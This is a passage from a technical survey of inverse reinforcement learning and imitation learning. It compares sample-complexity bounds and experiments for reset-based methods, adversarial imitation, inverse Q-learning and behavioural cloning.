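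Dexter and colleagues ran their experiments on random polynomial transitions with three actions. The estimation error in Z stayed within the predicted limit for k = 5, 15 and 25. The logarithm of the failure rate fell roughly linearly with n/k², as the theorem predicts, and problems with small β needed more samples. But the test of the full algorithm used γ = 0.7 and Δ = 1.45, so γΔ was about 1.02 and the theorem didn't apply.

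If the state has d coordinates with k functions each, taking products across coordinates gives k^d functions, and the grid also grows exponentially in d. Dexter and colleagues consider this unavoidable without more structure, because d coordinates with ten values each can encode any problem with 10^d states. They propose splitting the state into T groups of at most q coordinates, where the groups evolve independently of each other given the action. The learner can then solve each group separately and add the rewards, which takes on the order of T exp(q) times as long as a one-dimensional problem. In a helicopter, however, position depends on velocity and velocity on orientation, so most of the coordinates belong to one group.

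### Comparison with linear MDPs

Cutting off the series after k functions gives a linear MDP with kA features, one copy of φ_1, …, φ_k for each action. Both approaches therefore rely on the same kind of structure, but a general-purpose basis needs far more features than a well-chosen set does.

| Method | Known in advance | Environment access | Expert data | What grows with dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
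| Linear MDP, learning the feasible set | Features for transitions and rewards | Forward | Complete policy | Nothing, if the number of features stays fixed |
| Kamoutsi and colleagues (2024) | Functions for rewards and values, limits on slopes | Generative | Demonstrations | Sampled constraints, as (L/ε)^D |
| Dexter and colleagues | Orthonormal basis, cutoff k | Generative | Complete policy | Basis functions and grid points |

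The 2024 method makes the weakest assumption about transitions. It doesn't require them to be linear in a few features, but in exchange it must check the inequality throughout the space.

An earlier method, from *Efficient Performance Bounds for Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (Kamoutsi, Banjac and Lygeros, 2021), does without these checks. It approximates the visit frequencies by a mixture of a few chosen distributions, which in effect requires the slack to be non-negative only on average under each distribution. The algorithm alternates small updates to the mixture, the value function and the cost weights, using generative access and demonstrations. With T updates and m demonstrations, the learned policy's loss relative to the expert is at most of order log(1/δ)/√T + log(1/δ)/√m, plus an approximation error. The number of samples grows linearly with the number of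 features and doesn't depend on the number of states or actions.

This guarantee applies to a policy, not to the recovered reward, and the approximation error can be large. The value features must fit the values of whatever policy the algorithm produces, unless they meet a further condition. The chosen distributions must also reproduce the best policy's visit frequencies. For γ = 0.9, a summed absolute error of 0.05 in those frequencies adds at least 2 to the bound, and 2 is the largest possible loss on the paper's scale. In a space with many coordinates, a few distributions chosen in advance are unlikely to come that close.

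## The planning problem inside the loop, and restarting from the expert's states

Unlike the linear programs, most practical methods alternate between updating a reward and updating a policy. In the usual procedure, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes it, the learner proposes a reward under which the expert does better than the learner has so far. The learner then uses reinforcement learning to find a good policy for that reward, compares this policy with the demonstrations, and adjusts the reward again.

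The loop tries to solve

min_{π ∈ Π} max_{r ∈ ℛ} [J^{π^E}(r) − J^π(r)],

where Π is the set of policies the learner can represent and ℛ is a set of candidate rewards. If a policy makes the largest difference small, it does nearly as well as the expert under every reward in ℛ, including the true one if ℛ contains it. The guarantees below are therefore about the policy and not about the last reward proposed.

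When the learner knows the environment, each round takes computing time, as in the min-max method for linear rewards. A learner with only forward access must also run episodes in the environment each round.

### Searching a tree for one leaf

Suppose an episode starts at the root of a binary tree, every action goes left or right, and after H steps the agent reaches one of 2^H leaves. The expert always goes left. In an example from *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Swamy and colleagues, 2024), the proposed reward is 1 at the expert's leaf but mistakenly also 1 at another leaf. If neither the expert nor the learner has visited that other leaf, the mistake can't be detected from the demonstrations. If the reward there is 2 instead, the learner has to find that leaf to get the best policy for this reward.

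For H = 20 there are 1,048,576 leaves, and each episode reveals one, so the chance of finding the misleading leaf within 1,000 episodes is at most 0.1%. Trying every leaf takes 21 million moves, or 12 days at one episode per second. For H = 40, it would take about 35,000 years at the same rate. Once the learner has found the leaf, the next reward function may reward a different one, and the learner would have to search again.

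In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) prove that on a tree with A actions at each node and horizon H, the standard loop needs at least on the order of A^H interactions to find a policy that loses less than half of the best return.

This bound applies only to the loop, not to imitation in general. Behavioural cloning, which fits a policy to the expert's actions by supervised learning, solves the tree with one demonstration and no interaction. The proof also assumes that the learner discovers rewards only by visiting leaves, but the learner already has the reward function it proposed. If it also had the transitions, it could trace the path back from the rewarded leaf. A learner that stores every transition therefore has to search the tree only once.

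The tree also lacks the structure that makes reinforcement learning efficient. Linear rewards that can single out any leaf need at least as many features as there are leaves, so d would be over a million. In a linear MDP with few features, the algorithm of Jin and colleagues solves each inner problem using a number of samples polynomial in d and H.

### Starting from states the expert visited

The demonstrations already show where a good policy goes, but the standard loop ignores this when it searches for a policy. Swamy and colleagues instead start the learner's practice episodes in states from the demonstrations. Their algorithm MMDP (moment matching by dynamic programming) learns a separate policy for each step, working backwards from the last. At step h, it does the following:

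1. Start the learner in states that the expert visited at step h.
2. Take one random action, then follow the policies already learned for the later steps.
3. Choose the policy for step h that does best against the expert's actions under the least favourable reward in ℛ.

In the tree with H = 20, trying both actions from each of the 20 states on the expert's path takes 40 short runs, with 420 moves in total.

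In general, Swamy and colleagues prove that an error of at most ε at one step takes on the order of

H³A² log(|Π||ℛ|/δ)/ε²

interactions, so all H steps together take H times as many. The number of states doesn't appear. A second algorithm, NRMM (no-regret moment matching), learns a single policy for all steps, which is more practical when episodes are long. It picks a random step, starts in a state the expert visited then, takes a random action and follows its current policy to the end. It then updates the policy using the data from all rounds so far. Each round has the same polynomial bound, and the number of rounds depends on how fast the average regret falls.

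Both results assume that Π contains the expert's policy, that ℛ contains the true reward, and that the learner can draw as many states from the expert's distribution as it likes. Neither establishes how many demonstrations are enough. They cover the number of interactions but not computing time, and choosing the best policy in a large class can be a hard optimisation problem.

The polynomial bound is also loose. With H = 20 and δ = 0.05, guaranteeing a loss below 0.5 in the tree takes about 13 trillion interactions under the bound, ignoring constants, while trying every leaf takes 21 million. The bound gives a smaller number than trying every leaf only once H reaches about 50.

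### Errors that grow with the square of the horizon

If the average error over the steps is ε, the policy from MMDP can lose up to εH² relative to the expert. NRMM has a similar bound, and Swamy and colleagues prove that neither can be improved in general. In their example, a wrong first action takes the learner off a cliff. If this happens with probability 0.02 and the learner then loses 1 at each of 20 steps, its average loss is 0.4. Only one practice episode in 20 starts at the first step, so the average loss in training is 0.02, or 0.001 per step. The true loss is H² = 400 times this per-step error.

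Standard training always starts at the top of the cliff, so it would measure an error of 0.02 per step. Its loss is at most H times that error, but making the error small can require the exponential search.

The classical worst-case bound for behavioural cloning also grows with H², and cloning needs no interaction. MMDP can still do better, because it learns which mistakes lose reward. In another example from Swamy and colleagues, a track has three rows, the expert stays in the middle one, and the learner is rewarded for staying in the top two. Suppose the learner's policy slips down a row at step 2 with probability 0.02 and then goes straight. Behavioural cloning copies the expert's first action, so the learner stays in the middle row and loses an average of 0.38 in reward over 20 steps. MMDP trains the first action with the later policies in place, so the learner moves up first and loses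 no reward if it then slips.

FILTER (fast inverted loop training via expert resets) mixes the two kinds of training by starting each episode in one of the expert's states with probability α and from the normal start otherwise. Its loss is at most the smaller of εH² and ε_RL H, where ε_RL is the per-step error from the normal start. But Swamy and colleagues don't prove that mixed training makes either error small in polynomial time. They explain that good performance on a mixture of two starting distributions doesn't easily translate into a useful bound for either one.

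### What the experiments with resets measured

Swamy and colleagues tested FILTER on three simulated walking and running tasks and on two versions of a large maze that a four-legged robot has to cross. For the walking and running tasks, each learner received 25 demonstrations, and the simulator sometimes replaced the learner's action with a random one. The baselines were behavioural cloning and moment matching (MM), an improved version of a popular adversarial method. MM starts every episode from the task's usual starting states. Over 10 runs, FILTER beat both baselines on four of the five tasks.

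A mixture with α = 0.5 worked better than α = 1 for locomotion, perhaps because the robot must learn to accelerate before it can match the expert's gait. In the mazes, α = 1 worked best. Swamy and colleagues did not run MMDP, because it would need a separate policy for each step and episodes can last 1,000 steps.

FILTER and MM both began their maze training with 10,000 steps of behavioural cloning, and on average half of their policy updates used the demonstrations, so the maze results did not come from resets alone. In *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ren, Swamy and colleagues (2024) ran FILTER on large mazes from the same benchmark, and it earned no reward. They attribute the difference to the expert data in the earlier training. Since MM had the same help, the 2023 comparison between the two still suggests that resets add something.

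### Staying near the expert without resets

Starting an episode in a chosen state is easy in most simulators and rarely possible elsewhere. Wu and colleagues give the example of a robot learning a backflip, since nobody can start it in mid-air, halfway through the flip. Swamy and colleagues also acknowledge the problem. Several later methods therefore start every real episode normally and use the demonstrations to guide the search.

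A simple option is to add the expert's transitions to the replay buffer, the store of past experience from which the learner updates its policy. Wu and Choudhury (2024) do this in *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping*, and also use the expert's next action to estimate the value of the next state. On four simulated locomotion tasks, their learner reached 70% of the expert's performance 2.1 to 18 times as fast as a maximum-entropy baseline. They give no bound. Wu and colleagues point out that a learner with expert data in its buffer may still try every path in the tree before concluding that the other leaves are worthless.

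Their own solution is to replace the inner algorithm with a pessimistic one, designed for fixed datasets, that gives low values to actions the data don't support. In the tree, the data contain no examples of going right, so the learner gives that action a low value and goes left. It still runs episodes and adds them to the data, which lets it learn to recover from its own mistakes.

The table shows how many rounds the learner needed to reach 90% of the expert's performance and stay there for five rounds. The first row uses soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm, with expert data in the buffer. The other rows use pessimistic algorithms.

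| Inner algorithm | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 148 | 92 | 597 | 113 |
| CQL | 99 | 48 | 107 | 52 |
| IQL | 78 | 180 | 6 | 16 |
| AWAC | 141 | 12 | 22 | 16 |
| LB-SAC | 25 | 150 | 34 | 26 |

Learning was faster with pessimism in 14 of 16 cases, although the averages come from only three or four runs. In a small maze, the pessimistic learner with CQL reached 97% of the expert's performance, compared with 74% for behavioural cloning and 21% for SAC. Wu and colleagues support the method with the tree example and these measurements, but don't prove a bound on the number of interactions.

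Ren and colleagues prove a theorem based on the observation that the learner only needs to do as well as the expert on average over the proposed rewards, and doesn't need the best policy for any of them. If a no-regret method chooses the rewards, no fixed reward in ℛ would have separated the expert from the learner much better than the rewards actually used. The average policy is therefore nearly as good as the expert's under the true reward too. In the tree, the learner can ignore the misleading 2 and collect the 1 at the expert's leaf.

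Two algorithms, HyPE and HyPER, use this result. HyPE fits action values to a mixture of expert and learner data. HyPER fits a model of the environment to such a mixture and resets to expert states inside the model, where resets are always possible.

The bound for HyPE requires two strong conditions. The class of value functions must contain the result of applying the Bellman equation to any of its members, and the environment must have low bilinear rank, a generalisation of low Bellman rank. Linear MDPs with linear rewards meet both. But ordinary reinforcement learning also needs only polynomially many samples under these conditions. The theorem also doesn't cover the tree example that motivates the method, because the tree doesn't meet the conditions.

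The difficulty for HyPER is model accuracy. If the model's average regret is 0.0001 and H = 20, the model term in the bound is 8, while the largest possible loss is 40.

| Method | Resets in the real environment | Proved bound on the loss | Proved bound on interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMDP | Yes | εH² | Polynomial |
| NRMM | Yes | Order εH² | Polynomial per round |
| FILTER | In a share α of episodes | Smaller of εH² and ε_RL H | None |
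| HyPE | No | Order H²/√M after M inner steps, plus H times the reward regret | Polynomial under the two conditions |
| HyPER | No | (ε_π + 2√ε_M)H², plus H times the reward regret | Depends on how fast the model improves |
| Expert data in the buffer, pessimism | No | None | None |

For HyPER, ε_π and ε_M are the average regrets of the policy and the model.

In Ren and colleagues' experiments, HyPE and HyPER learned faster than FILTER on locomotion tasks with 64 demonstrations. In the large mazes, HyPE did worse than behavioural cloning unless it used real resets. HyPER beat cloning without using real resets, and matched cloning with about a tenth of the interaction that HyPE with resets needed. *Coupled Distributional Random Expert Distillation for World Model Online Imitation Learning* (2025) reports better results than HyPE on three other locomotion tasks, again without a proof that the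 advantage is general.

*A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR* (Jain, Mohta and colleagues, 2025) applied a learned model to robot manipulation from camera images. The system starts with a policy from behavioural cloning, then learns a reward and a model of the environment. Before each action, it searches in the model for small corrections to the policy's plan. On 12 simulated tasks, it outperformed cloning trained on the same demonstrations, and cloning still did worse when given five to ten times as many. This is good evidence that search helps robots recover from mistakes, but the paper does not bound the number of interactions needed.

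### When the learner cannot do what the expert does

All the bounds in the table assume that Π contains the expert's policy. A robot with different joints or poorer vision than its teacher violates this assumption, and resets can then put it in states that it could never reach or couldn't handle.

*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) shows that a learner that knows the transitions needs few demonstrations in this case. It can compare every pair of policies in a finite class Π and pick one whose visit frequencies are close to the expert's. The number of demonstrations it needs grows only with log |Π|. The bottleneck is computation, since a class with a million policies has about 500 billion pairs to compare.

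They also quote an earlier lower bound showing that when a class of up to 2^H policies omits the expert's policy, any algorithm may need about as many queries as there are policies in the class. This holds even if the algorithm can ask for the expert's exact action values or has generative access. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a thesis, likewise concludes that access to the expert's values doesn't improve the guarantee when the class doesn't contain the expert's policy.

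Efficient learning therefore needs a further condition on Π. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues define a completeness error ε_Π. At the expert's states, it measures how much more a policy could gain by changing one action freely than by changing it within Π, for the worst policy and reward. With unlimited expert data, their algorithm GUITAR has a loss of at most

Hε_Π + H²ε + H√(log |ℛ|/n),

where ε is the error of the policy search and n the number of rounds. They emphasise that the first term is linear in H. But rewards here lie between 0 and 1, so no policy can lose more than H, and the bound says something only if ε_Π is below 1. As they acknowledge, the condition also doesn't capture whether a policy can recover from its own mistakes.

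GUITAR can also start episodes in states from other data, ideally those that the best policy in Π would visit. In one test, a barrier blocked the expert's route through a maze, and the learner had to find another. GUITAR was the only interactive method that solved it. However, its extra starting states came from the best policy in Π, which a real user wouldn't have. The test supports starting from such states, but it makes getting them look easier than it is in practice.

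Broadening the starting states also weakens the theoretical guarantees. If the starting states follow the expert's distribution exactly and Π contains the expert's policy, the learner can always match the expert by choosing the same actions. If they cover the expert's states in different proportions, the learner may accept worse actions in states the expert visits often in exchange for better ones elsewhere. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari, 2025) studies this kind of access with known rewards. It proves that the dynamic-programming method behind MMDP and GUITAR can fail even when Π contains the optimal policy. The method works if Π is complete, meaning that for every policy in Π, Π also contains the policy that takes the best action at each step assuming the original policy is followed afterwards. If Π need not contain an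 optimal policy, the paper proves that no algorithm can be efficient in general with such resets.

Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* that a learner only has to be able to represent the expert's value function, not the expert's policy, if it asks for the expert's action in states the learner itself reaches. This requires an expert who is available for questions, so recorded demonstrations aren't enough.

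### Training each part once

Methods such as GenPQR avoid the loop by estimating the expert's policy first and calculating a reward from it. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) does something similar for continuous actions. It fits a diffusion model, a generative model that learns how the log-probability of an action changes as the action changes. For a soft-optimal expert with λ = 1, this slope equals the slope of the optimal soft action value:

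∇_a log π^E(a | s) = ∇_a Q(s, a).

The method uses these slopes to train the value function and the reward once each, without searching for a policy under every candidate reward. Adding any function of the state to Q leaves the slopes unchanged, so they determine the reward only up to shaping.

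## Imitating the expert without identifying the reward

A learner that only has to act as well as the expert doesn't need to identify the expert's reward. As in the previous section's loop, it can find a policy π whose return is at most ε below the expert's under every reward in a class ℛ that contains the true one. The amount of data needed depends on the size of ℛ.

### Matching feature averages

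Suppose ℛ consists of the linear rewards r = ⟨θ, φ⟩ with ‖θ‖ ≤ 1, and let F(π) ∈ ℝ^d be the vector of average feature totals per episode under π. The return of π is then ⟨θ, F(π)⟩, so the most π can lose relative to the expert under any reward in ℛ is the length of F(π^E) − F(π). The learner therefore needs the demonstrations only to estimate the d entries of F(π^E).

Abbeel and Ng used this in 2004 for known environments. Their projection algorithm works as follows:

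1. Start with any policy and calculate its feature averages.
2. Use the expert's averages minus the learner's as reward weights, and find the best policy for that reward.
3. Mix this policy with the earlier ones in the proportion that brings the averages closest to the expert's.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the remaining difference is shorter than ε.

For example, let the two features be speed and distance from the car ahead, with totals scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Reckless driving gives (1, 0), overcautious driving gives (0, 1), and the expert's moderate driving gives (0.6, 0.4). If the learner starts with reckless driving, subtracting its totals from the expert's gives the reward weights (−0.4, 0.4), and overcautious driving is the best policy for these weights. A learner that drives recklessly in 60% of episodes and overcautiously in the other 40% matches the expert's averages, so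 it earns the expert's return under every reward that is linear in speed and distance.

The algorithm succeeds here without finding a reward that fits the expert, since under the weights (−0.4, 0.4) the expert earns −0.08 and overcautious driving earns 0.4. The mixture also never drives the way the expert does. If the true reward contains a heavy penalty for tailgating, which these two features can't represent, the learner may do much worse than the expert.

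By Hoeffding's inequality, d log(2d/δ)/(2ε²) demonstrations are enough to estimate the d averages with an error vector of length at most ε. For 50 features, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 19,000 demonstrations, regardless of the number of states. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) instead requires the weights to be non-negative and sum to 1. The loss is then at most the largest difference in any one feature's average, and about 380 demonstrations are enough for the same accuracy. For discounted rewards, *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (Moulin, Neu and Viano, 2025) lists the two counts as d/((1 − γ)²ε²) and log d/((1 − γ)²ε²), up to logarithmic factors. Both methods require known transitions and solve a planning problem in every round.

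### Adversarial imitation in an unknown environment

A learner that doesn't know the transitions has to run episodes to find out what averages its policies produce. Adversarial imitation does this in the alternating loop from the previous section, where an adversary picks rewards that favour the expert.

If ℛ contains every table of rewards between 0 and 1, there is one feature for each state-action pair, so the data requirements grow with S again. *Provably Efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning with Unknown Transitions* shows that, with a deterministic expert, an earlier method by Shani and colleagues needs Õ(H²S/ε²) demonstrations and Õ(H⁴S²A/(ε²δ²)) episodes.

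The paper's own method replaces some of the expert data with interaction. It uses half of the demonstrations to record the expert's action in every state they contain. If the expert is deterministic, a policy that copies these actions behaves exactly like the expert until it reaches an unrecorded state. The learner can therefore run this policy to estimate how often the expert visits each state on trajectories that stay within the recorded states. It needs the other half of the demonstrations only for trajectories that leave them. The learner then builds a model of the environment through reward-free exploration and searches in that model for a policy that matches the estimated visit frequencies. The final loss is at most twice the error in the estimated frequencies, plus twice the model's error in predicting returns, plus the optimisation error.

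In linear MDPs, the bounds on how much data the learner needs don't depend on the number of states. Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025), in *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, also show that the learner needs only feature vectors from the expert, not the expert's actions. A learner could therefore use a video that shows how a car moves but not what the driver does.

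After each episode, their algorithm shifts the reward weights towards features that the expert collects more of than the learner does. It then updates the policy using value estimates with exploration bonuses, as Jin and colleagues do. Large bonuses can make the estimates grow without limit, so the algorithm treats actions it has very little data on as if they probably led to an imaginary state with the highest possible reward.

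With H = 1/(1 − γ) and a weight vector of length at most W, the algorithm needs Õ(W²H²/ε²) expert samples and Õ(d³H^(9/2) log A/ε²) episodes. For W = 1, d = 50 features, A = 4 actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.5, this is about 400 expert samples and 22 billion episodes, ignoring constants and other logarithmic factors. The number of expert samples doesn't depend on d because the analysis bounds the length of the whole feature vector instead of the size of each entry.

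Moulin and colleagues prove that no method can reduce the number of expert samples by more than logarithmic factors, even with unlimited interaction. They also prove that some problems require on the order of dH²/ε² episodes even if the learner knows the expert's feature averages exactly. Those averages show which state the expert favours, but the learner still has to find out which action leads there. In the example this lower bound is 20,000 episodes, so a much more efficient algorithm may exist.

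*Provably Efficient Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning for Online and Offline Setting* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives an earlier linear method, with a regret bound that corresponds to about H³d²/ε² demonstrations and H⁴d³/ε² episodes. *Provably and Practically Efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning with General Function Approximation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to general function classes. Its method, OPT-AIL, uses online optimisation to choose the rewards and fits optimistic action values. Its demonstration and episode counts are both polynomial if the environment isn't too hard to explore.

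### Learning from the expert's states alone

Inverse Q-learning replaces the adversary's reward with an action-value function. This allows the learner to work from a fixed set of demonstrations, because of an identity that holds for any policy π:

(1 − γ)(J^{π^E} − J^π) = average of Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s) over the expert's states and actions.

The states in this average are the expert's, so the demonstrations contain a sample of them, and only Q^π is unknown. Moulin and colleagues' algorithm SPOIL (saddle-point offline imitation learning) has a "critic" that picks from a given class the function with the largest average difference. If Q^π is in the class, making this largest difference small also makes the true loss small.

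When the action values of every policy are linear in d known features, SPOIL takes the following steps:

1. Start with a policy that takes all actions equally often.
2. In each recorded state, subtract the policy's average features from the features of the expert's action. Let g be the average of these differences.
3. Set the critic's weights to θ = B·g/‖g‖, where B is the largest length allowed.
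4. Multiply the probability of each action by exp(η⟨φ(s, a), θ⟩), where η is a step size, and rescale the probabilities to sum to 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then return the policy from a randomly chosen round.

In the car example, suppose the demonstrations contain only states in the lane, where the expert holds steady. In the lane, the features are (1, 0) for holding steady and (0, 1) for turning, so in the first round g = (0.5, −0.5), and the critic favours actions with a larger first feature. On the verge, turning has features (0.5, 0.5) and holding steady has (0, 1), so the critic favours turning. The learner begins to favour turning on the verge, as the expert would, even though the demonstrations contain no states there.

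With returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the expected loss is at most 5ε after 2 log A/((1 − γ)²ε²) rounds, using on the order of d/((1 − γ)²ε²) recorded state-action pairs, up to logarithms. For an expected loss of at most 0.1 with 50 features, four actions and γ = 0.9, this means about 690,000 rounds and, before constants and logarithms, 12.5 million pairs. The analysis assumes that the critic's values never exceed 1/(1 − γ). Under the usual scaling of linear MDPs, weights of length B can produce values that exceed this limit by a factor of order √d, and both counts then grow by a factor of d.

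The theorem makes no assumption about the expert's policy. Moulin and colleagues tested SPOIL in a random linear MDP with 500 states, 1,000 actions and seven features. It performed well whether the expert was a simple softmax policy or a neural network. Behavioural cloning struggled with the neural network expert, even though its policy class contained that expert.

On three standard control tasks, SPOIL did about as well as IQ-Learn, the best-known inverse Q-learning method, and better than cloning. The neural version replaced the exact critic with gradient steps, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The comparison also used the best policy each method found, which a user without the true reward couldn't identify.

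The assumption about action values is strong because it covers every policy the learner might produce. Viano and colleagues make a weaker assumption, that the class contains the expert's action values, but this is enough only if the learner can query the expert. They construct two-step problems in which the class has two members, but any method that uses only recorded demonstrations needs on the order of S/ε demonstrations. With queries, their algorithm OVI (on-policy value-based imitation) avoids the dependence on S. It trains the policy one step at a time, so the distribution of states at each step is fixed before the learner optimises its actions there.

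A learner that knows the reward still needs structure in the transitions. In another family of two-step problems, the learner knows the reward exactly and may query the expert, yet it needs on the order of S/ε rounds. It knows which states are worth reaching, but it must learn separately for each starting state which action leads to one.

The table compares the main guarantees. It omits constants and logarithmic factors, except for log A and log N, and uses H for 1/(1 − γ) in discounted problems. N is the effective number of functions in the class, and R is the largest possible return.

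| Method | Assumptions | Expert data | Episodes | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng | Linear reward, known transitions | dH²/ε² trajectories | None | A planning problem per round |
| Shani and colleagues | Finite states, deterministic expert | H²S/ε² trajectories | H⁴S²A/(ε²δ²) | Grows with S |
| Moulin and colleagues, linear MDP | d known features | W²H²/ε² feature vectors | d³H^(9/2) log A/ε² | Polynomial, independent of S |
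| Xu and colleagues, OPT-AIL | General function classes, limits on exploration difficulty | Polynomial | Polynomial | Needs approximate solutions to two optimisation problems |
| SPOIL, linear | Every policy's action values linear in d features | dH⁴/ε² trajectories | None | Polynomial |
| SPOIL, general | Class contains every policy's action values | H⁸ log N/ε⁴ trajectories | None | No guarantee |
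| OVI | Class contains the expert's action values | H⁵R⁴ log A log N/ε⁴ queries | At most H times the queries | Needs an exact maximiser over the class |

### Pretraining the policy and the reward together

Adversarial imitation often takes many episodes, so researchers have tried starting it from a policy learned by behavioral cloning. This usually helps little, because the policy gets worse early in the adversarial phase. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) attributes this decline to the reward, which is still initialized randomly.

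CoPT-AIL clones the expert once, then uses the cloned policy as the first policy and its logarithm as the first reward. For a soft-optimal expert with temperature 1, log π^E compares policies exactly as the true reward does, and the log of the cloned policy approximates log π^E.

For finite state spaces, they prove that after K rounds with N demonstrations the loss is at most of order

C·SAH²/(KN) + √(SAH²/N) + √(SAH⁴/(KN)),

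up to logarithms. The first term comes from the initial reward. With a random initial reward, this term can be as large as 2H/K, and more demonstrations don't reduce it. C is the largest ratio between the cloned policy's and the expert's probabilities of visiting a state, which can be huge if cloning errors lead to states the expert almost never enters. The second term doesn't depend on K, so pretraining reduces the number of rounds needed but can't make up for having too few demonstrations. The algorithm in the theorem calculates action values exactly in each round, so the theorem doesn't bound the number of episodes either.

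The bound is also weak evidence that the random reward is the main problem. Ignoring constants, with 100 states, four actions, 20 steps and 100 rounds, 2H/K is the largest of the three terms only if there are more than about 4 million demonstrations.

The experiments are more convincing. They used three runs per method on eight simulated control tasks with continuous states. CoPT-AIL learned at least as fast as the best earlier methods on all eight tasks, and on four of them it came close to the expert's performance with far fewer interactions. Pretraining only the policy gave about the same learning speed as no pretraining and was unstable on two tasks. The bound doesn't explain these results, because it grows with S and the state spaces here are continuous.

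### Comparison with behavioural cloning

Behavioural cloning needs no model of the environment and no reward class. Its classical guarantee bounds the loss by εH² for an error rate of ε per step and episodes of H steps, so the guarantee is weak for long episodes. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that this dependence on H is partly a result of measuring errors step by step.

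Suppose a cloned policy would depart from a deterministic expert at one step in 1% of 20-step episodes, with rewards between 0 and 1 at each step. The average error per step is 0.0005, and multiplying it by H² = 400 gives a possible loss of 0.2. Counting whole episodes gives the same number more directly, because 99% of them match the expert's and the others lose at most 20 each. Longer episodes don't necessarily make departures more likely if the policy uses the same parameters at every step.

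Foster and colleagues fit the policy by maximum likelihood and measure its distance from the expert over whole trajectories. If the policy class Π contains the expert's policy, the squared Hellinger distance is of order log |Π|/n for n demonstrations. The loss is of order R log |Π|/n for a deterministic expert, where R is the largest possible return, and can be of order R√(log |Π|/n) for an expert that randomises. The horizon affects these bounds only through R and the size of the policy class. According to Viano and colleagues, this result removes the apparent advantage of querying the expert during training, provided that the policy class contains the expert's policy.

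*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that if Π doesn't contain the expert's policy, finding the policy in Π closest to it in Hellinger distance is computationally intractable. The paper also gives a modified form of cloning, but its misspecification error is of order H log W times the smallest squared distance achievable in Π, where W is the largest ratio between the expert's and a class policy's probability for the same action. For H = 20 and W = 10, the factor H log W is about 46. If the smallest squared distance is 0.01, the guarantee is then about 0.46, ignoring constants, while the largest possible squared distance is 2. SPOIL avoids this problem by making assumptions about the environment instead of the expert.

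Whether cloning needs fewer demonstrations than a reward-based method depends partly on whether the expert's policy or its reward is easier to describe. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* compares learning a linear reward with d features to learning a softmax policy that is linear in d features. When transitions are deterministic, both methods have errors of order d/n. Inverse reinforcement learning therefore has the advantage when a few features describe the reward but the policy is complicated. A driver's priorities might fit into three weights, for example, while the driver's choice at each junction depends on the whole road network. Cloning is the better choice if the policy is simple and no reward in the class produces it.

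With random transitions, a deterministic expert gives cloning another advantage. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) compares cloning, which needs on the order of log |Π|/ε demonstrations, with its adversarial method, which needs on the order of log N/ε², where N now measures the size of the reward class. For ε = 0.05, the adversarial method needs fewer demonstrations only if log |Π| is more than about 20 times log N, ignoring constants. Adversarial imitation has to estimate average outcomes, which are noisy because the transitions are random, whereas cloning only has to learn the expert's choices. But if ℛ contains a single reward, adversarial imitation is ordinary reinforcement learning and needs no demonstrations.

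Viano and colleagues used four control tasks to test how a limited policy class affects imitation. The expert was a network with 64 units per layer, and the learners had between 2 and 64. With 64 units, cloning performed well, and so did DAgger, which clones the expert's actions in states the learner reaches. Both got worse as the networks shrank, while OVI still performed well with the smallest ones. The experiments used a single network for all steps, whereas the theorem for OVI requires a separate policy for each step.

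In a synthetic problem with many optimal policies, OVI's return approached the expert's, but its behaviour remained as different from the expert's as before. This is acceptable under the weaker target, which only concerns returns.

### What is missing without a reward

A policy doesn't show which outcomes the expert was trying to achieve, so a user can't check whether the learner has identified the goal. The rewards that an adversarial method tries during training don't reveal the goal either, as the weights (−0.4, 0.4) in the driving example show. SPOIL's critic has the same limitation, because it selects the function that most favours the expert over the current policy, whether or not that function explains the expert's behaviour.

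The guarantee for an imitating policy also applies only in the environment where the expert gave the demonstrations. In the car with swapped actions, a perfect copy of the expert's policy would spend most of its time on the verge, whereas an agent with the true reward could replan for the new steering.
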